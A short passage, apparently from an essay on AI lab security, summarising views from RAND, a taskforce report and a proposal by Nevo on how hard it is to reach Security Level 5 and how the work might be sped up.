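Neither level will be quick to reach. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice still falls short of SL5, and that AI will probably automate AI research before any laboratory reaches it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to speed up the work.
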